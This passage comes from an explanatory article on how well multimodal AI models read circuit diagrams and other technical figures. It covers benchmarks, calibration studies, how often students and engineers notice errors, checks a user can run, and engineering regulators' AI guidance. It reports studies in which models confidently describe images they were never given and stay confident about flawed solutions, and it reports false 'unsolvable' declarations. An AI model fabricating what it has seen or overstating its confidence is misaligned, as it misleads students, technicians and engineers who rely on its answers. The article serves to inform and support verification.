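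A cleaner check for memorisation compares published problems with new ones of the same kind. Trashchenkov's software creates new cases by changing quantities such as loads and fault locations, and keeps a case only if the reference solver can solve it. The agent with GPT-5.5 averaged 0.973 out of 1 on the public cases and 0.995 on the new ones, and the other two agents also did slightly better on the new ones. If the agents had memorised the public answers, they should have scored higher on the public cases. Each set had only one case of each kind, so the comparison could still miss a small effect.

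### Right answers from wrong readings

A model can also misread a figure it needs and still give the right answer. *AMSbench* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the kind of circuits found inside analogue chips. In a drawing of an amplifier with more than 15 components, for example, a model could mistake transistors M1 and M2 for M3 and M4 when identifying the current mirror, a pair of transistors in which one copies the current of the other. Shi and colleagues report that models occasionally reached correct answers despite such errors.

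This is possible because amplifiers of the same type work in similar ways. A question about what the mirror does has the same answer no matter which transistors form it. But an engineer who asked the model which transistors to resize would change the wrong pair.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92% on AMSbench's reasoning questions but counted all the components correctly in only 65% of drawings. In its netlists, missing and invented entries together averaged 91% of the number of entries in the correct netlist. Shi and colleagues do not report how many correct answers came with a wrong analysis. Newer models have replaced all eight that they tested.

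### What to check in a published score

A score applies only to the version of the test that produced it. For example, in *All evaluations*, Artificial Analysis now lists HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 272 of which include an image. Scores on this set are not comparable with scores on the original exam. If a test's makers have corrected it, the reader should check how many questions they repaired, how many they removed, and whether they also reviewed answers that had counted as correct.

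Faulty reference answers also lower the highest meaningful score. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly scores about 95%, and a higher score suggests memorised answers or errors that happen to match the key. Differences between models near that limit may be due to the faulty questions. Comparing an LLM judge's marks with those of human experts also matters, and PLE reported no such comparison for its judge.

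The most useful report on a test with diagrams gives the model's accuracy with the figure, without it, and with a correct description in its place, along with the score expected from guessing. Results on unpublished problems help rule out memorisation. Marking the model's transcription of the figure separately shows whether its correct answers came from reading the figure correctly.

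## What a user can check and who is responsible

A published score is an average over many problems, but a user has to decide whether to trust a single answer. In the opening example, a model that reads the 6 V source upside down calculates 4.5 V at the node instead of 7.5 V, and its written solution looks just as careful as a correct one. A student who copies the answer loses marks. A technician who then measures 7.5 V on the real circuit may spend an hour looking for a fault that doesn't exist. A licensed engineer may use the number in a design that other people build. It would help all three if models expressed less confidence in their wrong answers.

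### Whether confidence reveals errors

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To calculate its expected calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

*VMMU* (2025), a test of Vietnamese questions with images, asked models for their confidence after each answer. GPT-4.1 averaged 96.8% confidence with a calibration error of 48.2 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 93.2% with an error of 33.8 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the most accurate but averaged only 56.7% confidence, with an error of 17.7 points. Calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so Gemini must have been right at least about 59% of the time. Because o3 was more accurate than Gemini, its stated confidence was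 too low on average.

Training can bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy on average without making it a good guide to whether a particular answer is right. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied small open models from the Qwen3-VL family. Calibration training cut the 8-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 40 points to 8. The researchers then showed the model pairs of written solutions that were identical except that one contained a false detail in the description of the image, a faulty step, or a wrong final answer. The model's confidence was on average 8.4 points lower for the flawed solution before the training, but only 6.5 points lower after it. False image details had the least effect.

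Some of that insensitivity is reasonable, because a solution with a false image detail could still end in the right answer and the model still had access to the image. It is harder to justify that the calibrated 4-billion-parameter version's confidence did not systematically fall after it wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 57% of its solutions. In one example, the untrained version used such phrases six times, reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

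Misread images seem to be a major source of such errors. *VL-Calibration* (2026), which introduced the training method, found that the most common cause of its models' confident wrong answers was a visual detail that the model had misperceived or invented. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined the fifth of answers that depended least on the image. On HallusionBench, which includes figure-reading questions, 25% to 30% of these answers from most of the models tested were wrong even though the model's confidence was above its own median.

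Disagreement between repeated answers is a better warning sign than low stated confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compared several signals on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with figures. The table shows how well three of them separated Qwen3-VL-8B's right answers from its wrong ones. A score of 1 means discarding the least confident answers first would remove every wrong answer before any right one, and 0 means doing so works no better than discarding answers at random.

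| Signal | No written reasoning | Reasoning on request | Version trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to its answer | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Accuracy rose from 64% to 70% and then 80% across the three columns, while the probability became useless as a warning. Welch and colleagues argue that the model has usually reached an answer in its reasoning before stating it, so the final words are highly predictable whether they are right or wrong. To test this on another set of image questions, they hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning. The score for probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, compared with 0.21 when they hid random words instead.

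Anyone can check whether a model's answers agree by asking the same question several times in new conversations, although ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. The check misses any error the model makes every time, and Gemini often repeated the same error when it reread the same upright grid. These experiments used small open models or models from 2025, so the calibration of GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 on technical figures remains unknown.

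### When the figure is missing

A missing figure should be the easiest error for a model to flag. Croteau and Heffernan tested this in *Seeing Is Solving* (*Journal of Educational Data Mining*, 2026) with 376 middle-school mathematics problems that cannot be solved without their figures. Six models from 2024 and 2025 attempted each problem three times with the figure and three times without it.

Without the figure, the models declined to solve the problem in 95.4% to 98.9% of attempts. Depending on the model, 0.3% to 3.0% of attempts produced a wrong answer and 0.9% to 2.7% produced a correct one by luck.

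Asadi and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about images they had not supplied. With no further instructions, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in AI tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The answer format probably explains part of the difference. Croteau and Heffernan required every response to include a field stating whether the problem was solvable, which prompts a model to check that it has the information it needs. They did not test the models without the field, and the two studies also used different models and questions. Still, before requesting a solution, a user can easily ask the model whether the question and figure contain everything needed.

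This precaution can also cause false alarms. Even with the figure present, the models declared the problem unsolvable in between 6.7% of attempts (Grok 2 Vision) and 31.7% of attempts (Grok 4).

Students who check only the final answer against a key can miss that the model misread the figure. Croteau and Heffernan examined one correct solution to each of 68 problems that at least one reasoning model solved and no other type of model did. In 15 of the 68 solutions (22%), the model had misread the figure. These problems were selected because the two types of model differed on them, so the rate may not apply to correct answers in general.

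### Whether people notice

Researchers do not yet seem to have measured how often engineers or students notice that an AI has misread a diagram. The nearest evidence comes from *VArsity* (2025), in which 30 power-engineering students looked for three errors in ChatGPT o1's solution to a problem about power factor correction. This correction reduces the current that a load draws for the same useful power.

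| Errors found | Students |
|---|---|
| All three | 11 |
| Two | 5 |
| One | 7 |
| None | 7 |

Together, the students found 50 of a possible 90 errors, or 56%. They knew that their task was to find mistakes, so people who just want an answer might find fewer. Solving the problem independently did not always help. One student did so before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and was unsure how to proceed.

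A user can be cautious about an AI solution and still be unable to check it. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions* (2026), 20 students each read an AI solution that the researchers had found to be correct. None accepted it after a first reading, but 12 had trouble following the mathematics. The eight who had solved at least part of the problem themselves could examine the physics and mathematics directly.

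Students may also misjudge which errors are common. Those in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) mostly reported invented references and false facts. The paper suggests that these errors dominate the reports because they are easy to check, while students who don't know the subject miss flawed reasoning. A reversed voltage source is similarly hard to spot unless the student checks the figure again.

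People sometimes trust AI too little. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) recorded 46 quiz attempts in which students ignored correct advice from ChatGPT and answered wrongly, compared with 13 in which they followed advice that was incorrect and irrelevant. But these counts depend partly on how often ChatGPT was wrong. When its advice was incorrect and irrelevant, students rejected it and found the right answer only nine times.

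Expertise helps, but studies outside engineering suggest that it does not remove the problem. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggested label was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and lay people 76%. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, showing people the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict raised their accuracy when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. No other form of help tested did both. For a technical problem, the equivalent would be to check the model's reading of the figure before looking at its answer.

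### What each check can catch

The checks available to a user differ mainly in their source of information. A check based on the model's own description of the figure cannot show that the description is wrong.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model's transcription with the figure | Misread values, polarity and connections | Wrong equations, arithmetic and conventions | One request, plus time that grows with the drawing |
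| Units and limiting cases | Many wrong formulas and impossible results | Plausible results, such as peak values reported as RMS | Pencil and paper |
| Independent second reading | Misreadings that occur in only one reading | Misreadings that both readings share | At least one more request |
| Simulation | Wrong equations and arithmetic | A misread circuit, or a current measured in the wrong direction | Software and a correct netlist |
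| Full review by a competent person | In principle, any error | Plausible errors that the reviewer overlooks | Up to the time needed to do the work again |

A user can check for misreading most directly by comparing the model's transcription with the figure. For the opening circuit, that means checking five lines, including one that gives the polarity of the 6 V source. A drawing with a hundred connections takes much longer, and the user may tire and miss one. The model may also depart from its transcription later in the solution. A user can reduce that risk by correcting the transcription and pasting it into a new conversation without the image, so that the model has only the corrected version.

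Units do not help with the reversed source, since both 7.5 and 4.5 are in volts. A limiting case can help, provided that the model gives its solution in symbols. With R₁ next to the 12 V source, R₂ next to the 6 V source and R₃ to ground, the node voltage is

V = (12/R₁ + 6/R₂) / (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + 1/R₃)

If R₁ becomes very large, the 12 V source is effectively disconnected. The 6 V source then feeds two equal resistors in series, so the node should be at 3 V. If the model read the 6 V source upside down, its formula contains −6 and gives −3 V, which contradicts the plus sign in the figure. If R₁ shrinks to zero instead, both the correct and incorrect formulas give 12 V, so the check doesn't reveal the error. A limiting case therefore tests only the parts of the figure that still affect the result in that limit, and the user has to work out the expected result from the figure.

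A calculation that mistakes a peak voltage for an RMS value passes both tests, because the units are right and the power still falls to zero when the voltage does. To catch the error, the user has to find out whether the question uses peak or RMS values.

A second reading is more useful if its errors are unlikely to match those of the first, which is why rotating the image helped on large grids. Using a different developer's model may also help, but models tend to fail on the same problems. In Croteau and Heffernan's study, Grok 2 Vision and o4-mini had the least overlap in the problems they solved. Their scores imply that both failed on about 38% of the problems, compared with 28% if their failures had been independent. Part of the overlap in failures occurs because some problems are harder than others. Two models that fail on the same problem may still give different answers, which would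 alert the user.

People can give up a correct answer when two models agree on a wrong one. In the quiz games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams abandoned correct first guesses more than 10% of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. A second reading can still be useful, and it can come from a cheaper model. *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks* (2025) tested 15 models on 102 physics questions with images and found that expensive models did not always beat cheaper ones. Scores ranged from 21% to 76%.

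Simulation costs little when the model writes the netlist itself, and the whole Georgia Tech procedure cost less than 50 cents per problem, excluding the human work. If the model misreads the figure, however, the simulation will contain the same error. A technician with access to the real circuit can catch the error by measuring the node voltage, which does not depend on the drawing, but this comes too late if the technician has already used the wrong value to choose which part to order.

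### What professional bodies require

Professional bodies broadly agree that using AI does not change who is responsible. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024), AI cannot be held accountable or replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The policy does not specify how engineers should check AI's work.

In Case 24-2, an ethics opinion titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considers an environmental engineer who uses AI to draft a report and to prepare plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

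NSPE's ethics board accepted the use of AI in principle but judged that the engineer had handled the plans unethically by not keeping "responsible charge" of the work. Responsible charge requires active involvement from conception to completion, so reviewing finished drawings without taking part in their design is not enough. The board also criticised the engineer for uploading the client's information without permission.

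The opinion is less clear about disclosure. Its discussion describes the AI's contribution as significant enough to warrant disclosure, but it concludes that there is no ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract requires it.

PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the engineering regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, requires engineers to verify AI outputs independently, using traditional methods or professional judgement. They must test a tool on problems with known answers, record its version and the checks they made, and disclose its use when it materially influences the work. The guideline's examples of inappropriate use include submitting unverified AI-generated drawings as final deliverables. Engineers who do not follow the guideline could face discipline, while the courts decide legal liability.

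Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, tells engineers in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) to treat AI results like those from software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. It also says engineers should not use a tool if they lack the competence to judge its risks and results. The comparison with a calculator works for responsibility but less well for reliability, because unlike a calculator, a multimodal model that passes a test may read the same figure differently on the next attempt.

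Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024), which Ontario's regulator has also adopted, recognises this lack of repeatability and suggests that engineers run a range of test cases and record the results. For projects with safety or environmental risks, it advises engineers not to rely on AI outputs unless they understand the processes and reasoning that produced them. This condition is hard to meet literally with a large language model. PEGNL accepts that engineers cannot inspect the internal logic of most such tools and asks for closer human review instead.

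Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) matches the checks to the risk. Improving the wording of a text needs only a basic review. A preliminary analysis needs a competent engineer to compare it with known data, calculations or standards. Work that affects design decisions or safety needs formal verification, traceable sources and an independent review. A model's reading of a circuit diagram could need either of the last two levels of checking, depending on what the engineer does with the answer.

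Much of this guidance also applies indirectly to technicians. Under the British Columbia advisory, an engineer who takes responsibility for delegated work must apply the same standard of care as if they had used the AI themselves. A technician who gets a value from a model should therefore tell the supervising engineer where it came from, because the engineer otherwise cannot know that the value needs this kind of check.

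### Whether an engineer's review is enough

One argument for relying on a responsible engineer is that engineers already sign work that draws on calculations by junior colleagues and commercial software, both of which can be wrong. They know which quantities matter, can choose a check that suits the risk, and may lose their licence if they are careless. Experienced engineers also read construction drawings much better than the models in DrawingVQA did. In the NSPE case, the report that the engineer thoroughly reviewed contained no inaccuracies, and the serious faults were in the plans the engineer only looked over quickly.

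The case against is that being responsible gives an engineer a reason to look carefully but does not make a plausible error easier to see. A solution based on a misread figure can be correct in every line after the first. The power-engineering students missed 44% of the errors even when they were looking for them, and the tutors often followed wrong suggestions in their own field.

Even a good reviewer may approve too many unusable designs if many of the designs they receive are faulty. In Google's engineering test, only 41.3% of Claude Opus 5.5's designs met every hard constraint. If a reviewer caught 90% of the unusable designs and approved all the others, about one approved design in eight would still be unusable. Google's tasks were deliberately difficult, so that share should be lower for routine work.

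The two sides partly have different kinds of review in mind. Reading through a finished solution gives little protection against a misread figure. Going back to the figure, or working out the critical values before seeing the model's answer, gives much more protection but uses up some of the time the AI saved. The NSPE and PEGNL requirements are closer to this second kind of review. Researchers could measure the difference by giving engineers AI solutions with known misreadings and comparing how many errors they catch when they read the solution first and when they start from the figure.
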